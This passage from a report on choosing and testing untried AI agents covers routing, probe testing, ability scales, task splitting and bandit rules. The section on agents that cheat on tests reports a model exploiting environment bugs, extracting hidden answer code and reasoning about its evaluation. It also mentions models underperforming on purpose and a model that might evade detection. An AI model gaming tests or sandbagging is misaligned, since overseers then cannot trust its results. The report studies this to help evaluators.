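where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money. Suppose λ is 0.5 per dollar, the incumbent model costs 10 cents a request and a new model costs 2 cents. On warranty clauses, the incumbent fails 4 percent of probes and the new model 6 percent. Their values are 0.09 and 0.07, so the new model gets the request. On liability clauses, where the new model fails 20 percent of probes and the incumbent 5 percent, the values are 0.21 and 0.10 and the incumbent keeps the work.

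Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the method on several collections of model answers. The largest, EmbedLLM, has answers from 112 models to benchmark questions. They used two thirds of the models to build the router and treated the other third, more than 30 models, as newcomers. They used a tenth of the questions as probes. On this collection, the router performed almost as well as one trained on all the models, including the newcomers.

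Having more groups leaves fewer probes in each. With 400 probes in 20 groups, each failure rate rests on about 20 answers, so an estimate of a true 10 percent rate has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. Fewer groups give steadier estimates but combine requests that are less alike. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse their router can do than an ideal one. The bound depends on how far a model's failure rate on a single request differs from its average for the group.

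*Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also adds new models without full retraining, but represents a request's difficulty separately from any model's profile. This is close to describing a task by the abilities it demands, which can help when the task itself is new.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the newcomer translates n probe contracts without failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The delegator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

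The table gives the exact number of clean trials for several bounds, and their cost at the bidder's price of $60. The first two bounds come from the earlier example, where the newcomer was worth hiring if its failure rate was below 45 percent when a failure cost $100, or below 9 percent when a failure cost $1,000.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|
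| 45 percent | 6 | $360 |
| 9 percent | 32 | $1,920 |
| 1 percent | 299 | $17,940 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | $179,700 |

The newcomer charges 40 dollars less per contract than the incumbent, so on price alone the 32-trial test pays for itself after 48 contracts and the 299-trial test after about 450. A delegator that buys a handful of translations a year can't justify the longer test, even if the agent is excellent.

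Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5 percent of tasks, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The delegator could allow one failure and still establish the 1 percent bound, but would then need 473 trials.

Bad agents can also pass by luck, especially if many of them take the test. An agent with a failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 299 trials. If 20 such agents try, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. An operator could get the same chance by entering one agent under 20 names.

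The trials must also be independent. If all 299 contracts follow the same template, the agent is repeating much the same test.

### When the real work differs from the test

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose the new agent fails 0.2 percent of ordinary contracts but 30 percent of those with an unusual indemnity clause, and one real contract in ten has such a clause. Its failure rate on real work is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.2 percent. If all 299 probes are ordinary contracts, the agent has a 55 percent chance of passing every one, and the orchestrator would then believe that the agent's failure rate on real work was below 1 percent.

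More trials of the same kind would help little. If the test bounds the failure rate at b, but a share w of the real work is of a kind the test leaves out, the overall failure rate could be as high as (1 − w) × b + w. If b is 1 percent and w is 10 percent, this upper bound is 10.9 percent, and even an infinitely long test would only lower it to 10 percent. The orchestrator would do better to replace some of the ordinary probes with contracts drawn at random from its recent work.

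Jitkrittum and colleagues measured how a mismatch between probes and requests affects routing. They built routers from the prompts in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and tested them on EmbedLLM's benchmark questions. The most robust version, which grouped prompts by a few broad attributes, reached at most 55.8 percent accuracy, while a simple baseline that ignored the content of the request reached 51.9 percent. Another method, which relied on the individual probes closest to each request, did worse than this baseline across the range of costs. Badly matched probes can still be useful, but only if the delegator draws no more than broad conclusions from them.

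### Agents that cheat on tests or recognise them

An agent can also get the right answer by cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same setup.

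The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

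A delegator with its own probes faces the same choice. Suppose a new agent takes 100 probes, translates 80 correctly, gets 5 wrong and copies the other 15 from an answer file it was not supposed to open. Its success rate is 95 percent if copying counts as success, 94 percent if the delegator discards the copied answers, and 80 percent if copying counts as failure. Real contracts don't come with an answer file, so the 95 percent figure is no use for predicting how the agent will do on them. Discarding the copied answers assumes that the agent would have done as well on those 15 probes as on the rest, which is doubtful if it copied them because they were hard. The 80 percent figure may understate the agent's ability, but it is the safest to use. The copying is also a reason to trust the agent less, even if it translates well.

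An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, or it may do worse on purpose, as frontier models did in some of the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, though METR's testing focused on capability, not on such behaviour.

METR nevertheless found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. This seems right, and it limits what good behaviour on a test can prove. METR thinks that telling a well-behaved model from one that evades detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which someone buying translations will not have.

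### Shadow running

Shadow running makes a test harder for the newcomer to recognise because the tasks are real. For a month, the orchestrator could send every contract to both the incumbent and the newcomer, deliver the incumbent's translation and compare it with the newcomer's. The test then automatically matches the current work, including rare clauses that nobody thought to put in the probes. Each contract costs 160 dollars to translate instead of 100.

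The delegator has no answer key, but it can concentrate on the contracts where the two translations differ in substance. If the incumbent fails on 5 percent of contracts, the newcomer fails on 2 percent and their failures are independent, exactly one of them fails on 6.8 percent, so a lawyer would have to settle about seven contracts in 100. This method misses any mistake that both agents make, and shared mistakes are more likely if the agents run on the same model.

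Some tasks are difficult to run in shadow. An agent that sends emails or makes payments has to work with those actions blocked, and it may notice that what it does has no effect. In a negotiation, the other side responds only to the incumbent's offers, so the delegator never learns where the newcomer's offers would have led. Shadow runs can also expose confidential information, since a newcomer translating a contract reads all of it even if nobody uses the translation. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks needing a lot of sensitive context create more privacy risk.

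Like other tests, shadow running is better at revealing incompetence than dishonesty, because a dishonest operator can wait to cheat until the orchestrator starts using the agent's work.

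## Predicting success on a task of a new kind

The incumbent translator has a long track record, but it has never negotiated anything like the supply contract's indemnity clause, which determines who pays if the goods cause harm. The orchestrator has never delegated a negotiation, so it has no past negotiations to use as probe tasks.

The orchestrator can still estimate the agent's chance of success. It can compare what the negotiation requires with what the agent has shown it can do, base the estimate on how long a skilled human would need, or split the job into parts that the orchestrator already knows how to judge.

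### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory is a method for analysing exams. It puts test-takers and questions on the same scale, giving each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent if the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units higher.

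*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this model to AI agents' attempts at 250 security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the model gives success rates of 77, 61 and 42 percent for three tiers of agent. These rates imply that the top tier's ability is 1.2 units above the task's difficulty and the bottom tier's is 0.3 units below it. On a task one unit harder, the three rates would be 55, 37 and 21 percent.

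This doesn't yet help with the negotiation, because researchers estimate a task's difficulty from the results of agents that have tried it, and the orchestrator has no such results. The Rasch model also gives each agent only one ability, so an agent that is more likely than another to succeed at one task must be more likely to succeed at every task. The orchestrator would have to assume that the best translator is also the best negotiator.

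### Matching demands to abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the single measure of difficulty with 18 demands. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling what other people think. Five are fields of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

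They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate the success rate at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than 3, so that a model was less likely to fail for an unrelated reason.

The result is a profile of each model's abilities that a delegator can compare with a task's demands. In the researchers' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

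A profile also helps explain why a good record may not carry over. Suppose translating a contract and negotiating a clause both require level 3 in legal knowledge, but translating requires only level 1 in modelling other minds, while negotiating requires level 4. The incumbent's 400 translations are then good evidence that it has the legal knowledge to negotiate, but almost no evidence that it can work out what the supplier will accept.

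Zhou and colleagues turned profiles into probabilities by training a separate predictor for each language model. Its inputs were a question's 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table compares the demand-based predictor with two that used the question's text. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

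| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predicted success better than the fine-tuned model only on new tasks, which is where a delegator needs the advantage.

A delegator also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate, because it compares them with a threshold such as the 0.91 in the earlier example. The demand-based predictor's probabilities were close to the actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 on new benchmarks.

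Predictions may be less accurate for the negotiation. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's leading agents are more like o1 than GPT-4o in this respect, so 0.71 is probably the better guide. The battery also has only about 300 questions that require modelling other minds, the ability that a negotiator may need most. Nearly all of its questions resemble exam questions, and few involve dealing with someone who reacts.

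Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is close to the AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 that the 2025 version reports for those two models on familiar tasks. If the summary's figure comes from those AUROCs, it is not the share of forecasts that came true, and it doesn't apply to new kinds of work.

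*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the approach to workplace tasks using a battery of 19,535 questions. None of the questions reaches level 5 on any scale, and few reach level 4. A profile built from these questions can show that an agent can handle all of them, but any estimate for a task harder than these is an extrapolation.

A coarser rating may be enough for a first guess. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates work tasks on four levels, from no meaningful role for AI to full delegation, based on what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. A delegator could use a task's rating as a prior for how well a typical agent would do it, but the rating doesn't help to choose between two agents.

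### Predicting the difficulty of longer jobs

Agents often work through many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) adapted item response theory to coding tasks of this kind. They estimated the difficulty of known tasks from agents' results, then trained a simple model to predict difficulty from features of the task. A language model supplied some of these features by rating, for example, how much specialist knowledge a task requires and how easily the result can be verified.

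Ge and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks held out of training. It scored an AUROC of 0.70 on one and 0.74 on the other. Predicting from each language model's past success rate alone scored 0.57 and 0.64, while a version given the results in advance scored 0.91 on both. They advise treating the predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate.

Even this may be optimistic for a delegator, because the predictor could see a correct solution and the tests that a solution had to pass. An orchestrator delegating its first negotiation has no correct solution. When the predictor had only the problem statement, its score on new tasks from one familiar benchmark fell from about 0.85 to 0.79.

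A predictor can also have a respectable AUROC and still predict poorly. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected the results of 497 agents on 17 benchmarks and found that assigning the same difficulty to every task scored 0.715. Their AUROC pools the agents, so a predictor can score well by separating strong agents from weak ones, even with no information about the tasks. Zhou and colleagues scored each language model separately. Assigning every task the same difficulty would score 0.5 on their measure, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

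Krsteski and Meyer checked whether their predictor could rank tasks by difficulty. Its rankings had a correlation with actual difficulty of 0.40 when it had trained on similar tasks and 0.23 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. If the difficulties and the predictions both follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.23 picks the harder of two tasks about 58 percent of the time. That accuracy is too low to justify a contract on which a mistake costs $1,000.

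Predictions about a new agent on a familiar benchmark were much better when its components were known. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for its language model and one for its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model). For new combinations of known models and scaffolds, the predictions scored 0.93 and 0.92 on two benchmarks, close to the upper bounds of 0.95 and 0.94. The method's estimate of an agent's ability before it had attempted any tasks was about as accurate as an estimate based on ten randomly chosen test tasks. The method does not work for an agent built on an entirely new model.

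### The time a skilled human needs

A simpler measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a person. METR's time horizons use this measure. In late 2025, METR estimated from its original suite of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, meaning that it would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Its estimated 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes.

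METR assumes that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. For a task that takes a human t minutes, this means

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^k)

The 80 percent horizon, 27 minutes, determines k. The probability of success at that length is 0.8, so (27/289)^k must equal 0.25, and k is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. For a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 is about 0.60, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.60), or about 63 percent.

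| Time a skilled human needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91 percent |
| 27 minutes | 80 percent |
| 2 hours | 63 percent |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50 percent |
| 16 hours | 33 percent |

Each doubling of the task's length reduces the odds of success by a third. The curve is fairly flat, so a delegator that needs a 91 percent chance of success could use the agent only for tasks of up to about five minutes, even though its headline horizon is nearly five hours. METR later re-measured Opus 4.5 on a revised task suite, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not METR's latest estimate.

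The curve is closely related to item response theory. If a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, the Rasch formula becomes the one above. Ge and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *Bridge*, which found this linear relationship. A delegator can then estimate difficulty without results from other agents, by asking an experienced negotiator how long the job would take.

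Using the curve outside the field it comes from is risky. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success. For a supply contract that takes a skilled human six hours to translate, the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 47 percent chance of success, but the incumbent translator in the example gets 95 percent of such contracts right. Translation is slow for people because there is a lot of text, and length is much less of an obstacle for a language model.

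Human time is a poor measure of difficulty when the human and the agent start with different knowledge, so the curve can also overestimate the agent's chance of success. A company's lawyer might need only ten minutes to decide whether to accept a cap on liability because she has dealt with the supplier for years. The curve gives an 88 percent chance of success on a ten-minute task, but the agent knows nothing about those dealings.

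If an agent has results on tasks of various lengths in the relevant field, the delegator can fit a separate curve to them. Otherwise, the delegator should allow for a wide margin of error, because horizon estimates are uncertain even within software. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. With the same value of k as above, that range implies a success rate between 63 and 85 percent on a two-hour task.

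### Splitting the task

A delegator can break the job into parts instead of estimating it as a whole, and some of the parts may be familiar. The negotiation, for instance, involves finding the indemnity terms the buyer has accepted before, drafting a counter-offer within a set limit, and translating the supplier's replies. The incumbent already has a track record in translation, and the orchestrator can check the earlier terms against its files.

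Tomašev and colleagues propose a strict way to split up tasks, which they call contract-first decomposition. The delegator may hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test. They also suggest that the delegator draw up several ways to split a job, get estimates of success, cost and duration for each from the available agents, and keep the rejected plans in case circumstances change.

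Splitting a new task into parts that can be checked makes the lack of a track record less important, since the delegator can judge each result directly. It also adds more places to fail. If a job has ten independent parts and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To reach 95 percent for the whole job, the agent would need to get each part right about 99.5 percent of the time.

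Checks can recover most of the loss. The table shows what happens to the ten-part job if the agent gets one retry for each failure the delegator catches.

| Checking and redoing | Chance that all ten parts are right |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60 percent |
| Checks catch every failure, and 95 percent of second tries succeed | 98 percent |
| Checks catch 80 percent of failures, and 95 percent of second tries succeed | 89 percent |
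| Checks catch every failure, but half of second tries succeed | 78 percent |

When an agent fails at a new kind of task through bad luck, it may well succeed on a second try. But an agent that failed because it doesn't understand indemnities, for example, will probably make the same mistake again. The delegator would do better to give the failed part to a different agent, preferably one built on a different model.

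Most of the extra cost in this example comes from the checks, because only one part in 20 fails the first time and has to be redone. If checking a part costs as much as doing it, the total cost roughly doubles.

Splitting a task without checking the parts can be worse than leaving it whole. According to its curve, Opus 4.5 has a 63 percent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 79 percent chance of completing a half-hour one. If the delegator split the two-hour task into four independent half-hour parts, the chance of getting all four right would be 39 percent. If the delegator also checked each part perfectly and allowed one equally reliable retry of any that failed, the chance would be 83 percent. The 39 percent is probably too pessimistic, since the parts of one job tend to be easy or hard together, but the comparison shows why Tomašev and colleagues make verification a condition of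 delegating.

Some jobs are also hard to split. The best counter-offer on liability may depend on what the buyer will concede on insurance, so an agent that handles each clause separately could get a bad deal overall. The orchestrator can't easily verify a concession either, because it never learns what the supplier would have accepted. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator mark such parts for a human. The plan for splitting the job is untested too, and checking each part won't reveal what the plan left out.

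### Asking, approving or keeping the task

If the estimates are too uncertain to act on, the delegator can have the agent ask questions before it starts. For example, "Negotiate the indemnity clause" doesn't specify how much liability the buyer can bear or whether it would rather lose the supplier than accept more. An answer clarifies the task, though it doesn't make the agent a better negotiator. The delegator can also require approval before the agent sends an offer, but this works only if the person approving can recognise a bad offer. Otherwise, the delegator can keep the task, though an orchestrator that has never negotiated may have to hand it back to its user.

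The first two options depend on the agent stopping when it should. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, such as a user asking an agent to clean up a downloads folder. In each, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students independently labelled the right response, and at least two agreed in 149 cases.

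Agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain words, such as those associated with risk, and it matched the students' majority in 69 percent of cases, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark also has 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule's decision changed in only nine of these pairs (19 percent), while the models responded to the difference in 46 to 71 percent of them.

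Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools, and the result was more worrying. All ten models stopped to ask less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements, but ended only 4.2 percent of the tasks with a question to the user. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the models had to come up with the action themselves in the tasks. The result is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of when it would ask.

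Explicit rules worked far better. When a written policy settled what to do, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 percent of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. An orchestrator should therefore give the agent a rule, such as "ask before making any offer that raises our liability above $50,000", rather than tell it to use its judgement about when to check in. However, these tests used simple, artificial cases, and with a new kind of task the delegator may not foresee every situation that needs a rule.

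The delegator also has to answer the question the agent asked. When a model asked only for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led it to act 97.5 percent of the time, but the same reply led to action only a third of the time when the model had asked about timing. An orchestrator that automatically approves every request could leave some of its agents stuck.

### Whether people carry trust from one task to another

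A person who has seen an agent translate well may expect it to negotiate well too. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied a related question with 20 computer-science undergraduates who had never used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. Each student had it do five tasks: find a payment deadline in a folder of files, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

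Trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. The wish for approval averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others. High stakes alone didn't explain the difference, because trust averaged 3.80 for the assignment check, where a mistake could mean submitting the wrong file. The students could look at that file before submitting it, but the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students commented on this, and many were uneasy even though they thought the email was good.

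In *DelegationBench*, making an action's result visible to other people hardly changed how often the models acted, so a delegator that cares about what outsiders see should also write that into the rules.

The study doesn't establish that people avoid wrongly carrying trust over from one task to another. The students rated their trust after seeing how each task went, so the ratings don't measure what they expected beforehand. They also thought the agent did worse on the email, rating its success at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 on the other tasks, which may explain some of their lower trust on that task.

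There is some evidence that expectations do carry over. Pochampally and colleagues cite Biswas and others, who found that people's expectations of a multi-purpose AI system depend on their earlier experience with it and change only slowly from task to task. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true, because people could keep a general impression of an agent's competence but decide separately for each task how much control they want. In that case, the manager who hired the translator might insist on approving every offer in the negotiation and still be too confident that the offers are good.

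## Deciding when to try an untried agent

A delegator can learn only so much about an agent without using it. The next step is a trial task, which is real work given to an untried agent partly to learn how well it performs. Unlike with a probe, the delegator needs the result, so a failed trial does as much harm as any other failed job.

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and picks one for each play. Each play produces a payout and some information about that machine, but none about the others. The orchestrator's candidates are like the machines. If the orchestrator gives the contract to the incumbent, it will probably get a good translation but learn almost nothing, since it has already seen 400 of the incumbent's translations. Giving the contract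 to the newcomer is riskier, but the orchestrator will learn much more.

Researchers judge a rule for making these choices by its regret, which is the number of successes the delegator would have had by always using the best agent, minus the number it actually had.

### How a better newcomer gets locked out

Suppose the orchestrator also buys translations of technical annexes, which are harder than ordinary contracts. The incumbent gets 80 percent of them right, and both agents charge the same. The orchestrator's prior for the newcomer is 0.5, so a greedy orchestrator, which always picks the agent with the highest estimated success rate, never gives the newcomer a first job.

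A higher prior solves only part of the problem. If the newcomer starts at 0.85, it gets the first annex. But under the trust formula, a failure on any of its first four jobs brings its estimate below 0.8, and the orchestrator permanently returns to the incumbent. A newcomer with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 34 percent chance of losing its place this way.

Greedy choice corrects overestimates of a newcomer, because an overrated agent keeps getting work until its failures expose it. It doesn't correct underestimates, because an underrated agent gets no more work. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which a greedy delegator tries two agents once each. If the better one fails and the worse one succeeds, the delegator uses the worse one forever. According to earlier results that the paper summarises, this outcome remains fairly likely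 even after many initial trials, or when the delegator is modestly optimistic about agents it has seldom used. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that the probability of this outcome is at least proportional to the difference between the two agents' success rates, so the risk remains even when that difference is large.

Greedy choice can work well when there are many candidates. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes this as "free" exploration, because the delegator moves on when an agent disappoints and, with enough candidates, is likely to reach a very good one. In one setting that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) analyses, the bound on regret improves as candidates are added, until their number reaches about the square root of the number of tasks (about 100 candidates for 10,000 tasks). This helps a delegator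 that starts with many newcomers and no incumbent, but not the orchestrator in the example, because the incumbent's estimate is higher than every newcomer's.

### When trials pay for themselves

Suppose the orchestrator knows that the incumbent's success rate is 80 percent, and thinks the newcomer's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It plans to give the newcomer five annexes before deciding which agent to use from then on.

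The newcomer's expected success rate is 0.5, so the orchestrator gives up 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 expected successes per trial, or 1.5 over five trials. After s successes in five trials, the newcomer's estimated success rate is (s + 1)/7. Four successes give 5/7, or 0.71, which is below 0.8, and five give 6/7, or 0.857. The orchestrator should therefore adopt the newcomer only if it succeeds in all five trials.

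If the newcomer's success rate is p, the chance of five successes is p⁵, which averages 1/6 over all values of p from 0 to 1. The trials lead to adoption one time in six, and adoption then gains 0.857 − 0.8 = 0.057 successes per task. The average gain is therefore 0.057/6, or 0.0095 successes per later task. At that rate, it takes about 158 later tasks (1.5/0.0095) to make up for the expected loss of 1.5 successes during the trials.

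The orchestrator can do much better by stopping at the first failure, since one failure already rules out adoption. It then runs the second trial only if the first succeeds, which happens half the time, and the third only if the first two succeed. The newcomer's estimated chance of success also rises with each success, so the expected loss from later trials is smaller.

| Trial | Chance that it takes place | Expected success rate if it does | Average cost in successes |
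|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.83 | −0.007 |

With early stopping, the trials lose an average of 0.377 successes instead of 1.5. The chance of adoption and the gain from it don't change, so the expected gains make up for this loss after about 40 later tasks. If a failed annex costs the orchestrator $1,000, stopping early reduces the average cost of the trials from $1,500 to $377.

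Five trials are still a crude test. A newcomer with a true success rate of 90 percent fails at least one of them 41 percent of the time, and the orchestrator then rejects it. But even a perfect test would gain only 0.02 successes per later task, because just one newcomer in five is better than the incumbent, with a success rate 0.1 higher on average. The orchestrator also needs enough later work of the same kind to benefit. An orchestrator that buys 20 annexes a year would need two years to make up for the trials, although other delegators might benefit from the results sooner.

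### Four rules for choosing

A plan of five trials is easy to analyse, but it doesn't cover cases where there are many candidates or where results keep coming in. Bandit algorithms choose again before every task.

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an agent at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1 and there are two agents, the newcomer gets at least 5 percent of the tasks, however badly it does. If its true success rate is 50 percent, the delegator loses 15 successes per 1,000 tasks indefinitely. Reducing ε over time removes this loss, but agents that arrive late then get few trials. *GreenServ* (2026), which describes a router that balances accuracy against energy use, tests a version in which ε starts at 1 and decays to a minimum of 0.01. If ε falls by 2 percent with each request, it reaches the minimum after about 230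 requests. A model that joined a pool of 16 at request 1,000 would then get, on average, about one random trial in the next 1,500 requests. A delegator that uses a decaying ε should therefore raise it again whenever a new agent arrives.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules give each agent a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, an agent with n completed tasks gets the score

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

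where t is the total number of tasks so far, and the delegator picks the highest score. An incumbent with 320 successes in 400 tasks scores 0.8 + 0.17, or 0.97. An agent with no tasks has an infinite bonus, so it always gets the next one. If the outcomes are independent and each agent's success rate stays fixed, regret grows much more slowly than the number of tasks, so the average loss per task shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is for the long run, and early trials can be expensive. In this example, a newcomer that always failed would get 13 annexes in a row before the incumbent got another.

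Thompson sampling uses the whole range of uncertainty about each agent. Before each task, the delegator draws a random success rate for each agent from its current beliefs and picks the agent with the highest draw. If the newcomer's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it has a 20 percent chance of drawing above 0.8 and getting the first annex. That chance would fall to 4 percent after one failure or rise to 74 percent after five successes. The long-run guarantees are similar to those for UCB and also assume fixed success rates. The prior matters too, because a delegator wrongly confident that a newcomer is bad will almost never draw a high rate for it.

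The Gittins index takes account of how much future work there will be. It compares the newcomer with a hypothetical agent whose success rate is known exactly. The newcomer's index is the success rate at which using that agent from the start would be just as good as trying the newcomer first, with the freedom to switch at any time. The calculation counts each task as worth a fraction γ of the one before. If γ is 0.9, all future work is worth about ten tasks, the newcomer's index is 0.70, and the orchestrator should stay with the incumbent. If γ is 0.99, the work is worth about 100 tasks, the index is 0.87, and the orchestrator should try the newcomer.

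Always choosing the agent with the highest index is guaranteed to give the best expected result only if the priors are right, the value of future work shrinks at a constant rate, and an agent's prospects change only when the delegator uses it. The agents must also be independent, so the guarantee fails if two of them run on the same model and a trial of one gives information about the other.

The table shows how the rules treat the newcomer in the example.

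| Rule | Chance of getting the next task with no record | Chance after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| UCB | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Thompson sampling | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| Gittins index, γ = 0.99 | 100 percent | 0 |

The choice of rule may matter less in practice than these differences suggest. *GreenServ* compared three rules on 2,500 benchmark questions, using features of each question to help choose a model. Regret averaged about 398 for epsilon-greedy, 400 for Thompson sampling and 412 for a form of UCB. Without the features, epsilon-greedy's regret rose to 466, so knowing the kind of task made more difference than the choice among the three rules.

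### What a better prior saves

An informative prior, such as one based on similar agents, can greatly reduce the trial work needed. The table repeats the calculation for five fixed trials with three priors, each counting as much as two imaginary jobs.

| Prior | Cost of five trials | Chance of five successes | Estimate after five successes | Break-even in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6 percent | 0.80 | Never |
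| 0.5 | 1.5 | 17 percent | 0.86 | 158 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 38 percent | 0.91 | 12 |

With a prior of 0.3, even five straight successes only make the newcomer look as good as the incumbent, so the trials can't improve the decision. If the prior is 0.7, an orchestrator that stops at the first failure recovers, on average, everything it gives up by trying the newcomer within the five trials.

The certainty of the prior also matters. If a prior of 0.5 has the weight of 20 imaginary jobs instead of two, five successes raise the estimate only to 0.6, and the trials are pointless. When two newcomers have the same prior estimate, the one the delegator is less sure about is usually the better one to try, because it is more likely to be excellent.

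*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested good and bad priors in a router that used a form of UCB to choose among three language models. Without a prior, the router's median regret over 1,824 prompts was 78. A prior from representative past data reduced this to 65 when weighted as 10 observations and to 56 when weighted as 1,000. Even a prior based only on maths questions, on which the three models did almost equally well, helped at every weight.

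Taberner-Miller also tried a prior that swapped the best model with the worst. With a weight of 10 it did no harm, because the router quickly corrected for it, but with a weight of 1,000 it raised median regret to 107. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the router without a prior also explored more. It still supports using whatever prior is available but giving it little weight until there is evidence that it predicts well.

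### Limiting how much exploration can cost

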